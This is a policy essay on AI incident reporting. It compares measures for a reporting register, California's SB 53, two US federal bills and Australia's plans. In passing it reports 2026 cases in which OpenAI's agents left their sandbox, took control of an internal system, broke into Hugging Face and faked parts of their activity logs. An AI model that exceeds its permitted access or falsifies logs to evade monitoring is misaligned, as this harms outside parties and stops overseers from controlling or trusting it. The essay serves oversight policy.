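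Getting firms' permission to name them is the most promising remedy for serious incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some of theirs under their own names. The register could publish each firm's count of serious incidents, along with the share of its logs the firm has searched. Near misses are more sensitive and less often public, so the register should combine the counts across firms and publish the totals once a year.

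California will face this problem from 1 January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start producing an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the annual report to the governor and the legislature, and the individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

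The first summary may have few incidents to combine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reports. If the office has reviewed only one incident, removing the developer's name will do little to hide its identity. If it has reviewed none, readers could mistake the zero for evidence that nothing went wrong in 2026. The summary should therefore explain what the law leaves out. It will also cover incidents by the date of review, so an event from late 2026 could first appear in the following year's summary.

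### Measures of whether the system works

A receiving body should also publish evidence about its own performance. Six measures are useful, but each can mislead, and firms can improve most of them without improving safety.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Median reporting delay | Finding old incidents raises it | Leave old logs unsearched |
| Share of incidents first disclosed by outsiders | It falls if journalists and researchers stop looking | Publish just before a news story appears |
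| Share of fields completed | "Unknown" counts as an answer | Guess, or mark hard questions "not applicable" |
| Size of revisions | An uncorrected error produces no revision | File late, or never correct anything |
| Share of fixes confirmed | A narrow fix can pass while the cause remains | Describe the fault as narrowly as possible |
| Number of repeats | Better monitoring finds more of them | Describe a repeat as a new kind of failure |

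The 2026 cases show that the first measure depends heavily on whether developers search their own records. The six cases with enough dates have a median delay of between 86 and 101 days. Anthropic found four of them by searching its records, and without those four the median would be about 47 days. The searches made the record more complete but roughly doubled the median. The median for a recent quarter also looks too short, because the slowest reports have yet to arrive. The register should therefore compare quarters at the same age, for example a year after each one ended.

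The second measure depends on what counts as "first". Outsiders were first to publish four of the seven cases in which the first publisher is known. Philadelphia's police published one of the four only hours before Anthropic, which had told them about the false tip two days earlier. If Anthropic had published first, the outsiders' share would have been three in seven. The register should record who discovered an incident separately from who announced it.

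Completion rates need similar care. In the invented case of the laboratory orders, the first notice had an entry in all ten fields, but two answers were "unknown" and a third was withheld from the public. The register could publish both the share of fields filled and the share with a usable answer.

Confirming that a developer made a promised fix does not show that the problem is solved. In July, after its agents took control of an internal system, OpenAI took that system offline and resumed testing. An inspector could have confirmed this fix, yet other agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Inspectors should therefore also test whether the behaviour can recur elsewhere.

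A single score for each firm would hide these problems and give firms an obvious target. It would be better to publish the six measures together, check a sample of the underlying records, and let the receiving body classify repeats.

### What the laws cover

Voluntary reporting sits beside a growing number of legal duties, which differ in the events they cover as well as in their deadlines.

| Law or bill | Who must report | What they must report |
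|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including death, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in set circumstances, and some dangerous deception by a model |
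| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models defined by the money and computing power used to train them | Safety incidents connected with critical harms from those models |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and some dangerous deception |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Developers that the commerce secretary designates | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses |

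California's statute places its reporting duty on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the duty as one for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The law firm O'Melveny describes the civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large developers.

California's law also encourages developers to voluntarily report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, and members of the public can file reports too. But near misses don't qualify, however powerful the model. The state may also accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict, even if that standard is only guidance. A developer that chose this route would break California law by failing to meet the federal standard, so a voluntary federal practice could become binding on firms that opted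 into it.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The breach exposed Hugging Face's data but injured nobody, and most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. MultiState summarises catastrophic harm as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the bill was once broader, listing changes that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

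One category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives this exclusion as one reason OpenAI did not have to report.

That reading is open to question. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its agents would deceive the company. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer. The deception may still not have shown a high enough risk of catastrophe, but a ruling that an incident is not reportable can be just as provisional as a first notice, and officials should reconsider it when the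 facts change.

An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable aim, but a law meant to reveal how frontier models fail should probably cover cases where a model breaks into another company.

### Two federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have covered the breach as "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. But the bill's definitions don't explain what loss of control means. Developers could disagree in good faith about whether OpenAI lost control when its agents first reached the internet without permission in May, or only when they entered Hugging Face in July. Some might use the ambiguity to avoid reporting.

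The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in June, is broader. A developer would have seven days to report after it knew or reasonably believed that a reportable event had occurred. Reportable events include a model trying to gain unauthorised access to systems, so the warnings in May would probably have qualified. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, used or not, such as a model's ability to help build weapons.

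Moran's bill defines a near miss narrowly, as an event in which serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. If an agent tries to break into a power station and fails because the station's password is strong, the developer would report a near miss. If the developer's own filter blocks the agent, the developer generally would not report the attempt, unless it fell into another category. This keeps the number of reports down, but it can leave out cases where a safeguard only just worked, which can be as informative as cases where luck prevented the harm.

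The two bills also treat reports differently. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report in court or in an enforcement action against the firm that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Victims could still prove their case with other evidence, and agencies could use the information to prevent harm. This comes close to protecting the report without protecting the conduct it describes. But the bill would also bar governments from using the information to "regulate" the developer, which could make it hard to act on a pattern of minor failures. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, so a firm's lawyers would have more reason to edit them.

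Maximum penalties differ too. A large developer that filed 30 days late would face up to $1 million in California, if the state counted this as one violation. It would face up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under Moran's bill, because both would count each day separately. A $1 million penalty won't persuade a firm to report if it expects to lose $10 million in business by doing so.

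The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own duties to report catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have one set of rules, but states could no longer fill gaps in it. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in committee. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described separate Senate talks on a proposal it considered unlikely to pass, because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

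### What Australia decided

Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident on 10 November 2026. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to UA.News, the Guardian describes the recommendation more cautiously, as one to consider mandatory notification. The details can change until parliament passes a law.

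The deadline is also unsettled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report "immediately", while Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian press report, calls the length of the reporting period unclear. According to the same report, companies that file on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. They will need it because the government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would otherwise give them a strong reason not to report incidents.

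OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report data breaches by their AI agents, according to Reuters. Both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. A common duty would remove the disadvantage a firm faces when it reports and its competitors don't.

### The case for a compulsory minimum

Voluntary reporting works worst for the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover. A legal duty to report can help, especially if auditors can check the logs, but it needs a clear boundary and can't cover everything worth learning. These limitations are the main reason to combine voluntary and compulsory reporting.

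CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written when the United States had no significant legislation on AI incident reporting, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would take the others, and members of the public and journalists could report what they saw. All three would follow the same national minimum requirements so that the data could be compared. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, modelled on transport safety boards, and some automatic collection of technical data.

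The public channel should not depend on people contacting a government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. AI companies will probably hear most complaints first, so passing on the serious ones should be compulsory.

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, largely in response to that summer's incidents:

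1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. OpenAI chose the scope of the outside investigation into its own breach.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it.
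5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is the most urgent, because nearly all the known 2026 cases with a clear origin came from tests or other internal work. The fourth and fifth would also help voluntary schemes, since a firm can't give a full account of an event if nobody can identify the agent or the logs no longer exist.

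The first recommendation is harder to judge. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A duty to report only major harm would have excluded nearly all the incidents the hospital could learn from. But by another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If that held for AI, the nine cases in the earlier record of 2026 would imply up to 2,700 near misses, and a small agency would struggle to read that many reports carefully.

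### Objections to a legal duty

If the law requires reports, developers may submit narrow ones written by lawyers. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers answered unclear US rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems regulators had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Limiting the compulsory form to facts that others can check, such as dates and the organisations affected, can reduce this problem. Developers can give a fuller account of causes through the voluntary channel, with legal protection.

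Smaller firms have fewer people to do the paperwork. Few of them can train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the burden under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act will probably fall mainly on well-funded developers. Moran's bill could reach further, because it also covers some firms that substantially modify a designated model. But exempting small firms could leave some risks unreported. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that thresholds based on computing power miss risks from agents, which depend on how autonomous the agents are, what tools they have and where people use them. It also notes that the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what happens after others download it. Requiring small firms to report only serious events, on a short form, would be better than exempting them completely.

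Reports can also reveal security weaknesses, and a government database of them would attract attackers. SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to staff who need them, but that will not help if someone breaks into the database. A compulsory report should therefore describe what happened without including working attack code or stolen passwords.

### What other industries show

Aviation, healthcare and medical products all combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. US airlines must report certain accidents, while the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies and can send other reports to patient safety organisations.

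The best evidence for compulsory reporting comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study in which laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. In states that closed an encryption loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The threat of exposure may have made firms more careful. But complaints are an indirect measure of harm, and people notice a stolen identity more easily than an AI agent's visit to a website.

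Legal duties to report can also produce most of the data. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US regulator's main database for medical products come from device manufacturers that are legally required to file them. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Few companies joined the voluntary rail scheme, although aviation shows that a voluntary scheme with strong protections can attract many reports.

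There is no good evidence on whether a compulsory scheme makes firms file fewer voluntary reports. It might, if lawyers treated the legal minimum as the most a firm should disclose. No one has shown how much a duty to report would cost small AI developers, or whether it would make AI incidents less frequent. The laws are too new to provide this evidence, and the Hugging Face breach did not even trigger California's law.

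### Where to draw the line

A reasonable compulsory minimum would cover three things:

- an AI system that seriously injures someone, or acts on an outside party's systems without permission, including during tests
- the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a model that its developer can't stop
- a yearly statement of which logs the developer has searched, even if it found nothing

The first item should cover all nine cases in the earlier record of 2026, depending on how the law defined "without permission". It would also cover many trivial events, such as an agent filling in a harmless web form. Developers could list these once a quarter and report only serious cases individually. The yearly statement would help readers distinguish a safe developer from one that hasn't looked for incidents.

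Reporting causes, lessons and most near misses would remain voluntary. The drawback is that a firm could keep quiet about warnings like those OpenAI had in May and June if it believed they had affected nobody outside the company. Lawmakers could begin with the voluntary channel and have auditors check a sample of each developer's internal alerts after a year. If the auditors found many serious unreported near misses, there would be a strong case for making those reports compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that policymakers adapt thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the measures they are based on.
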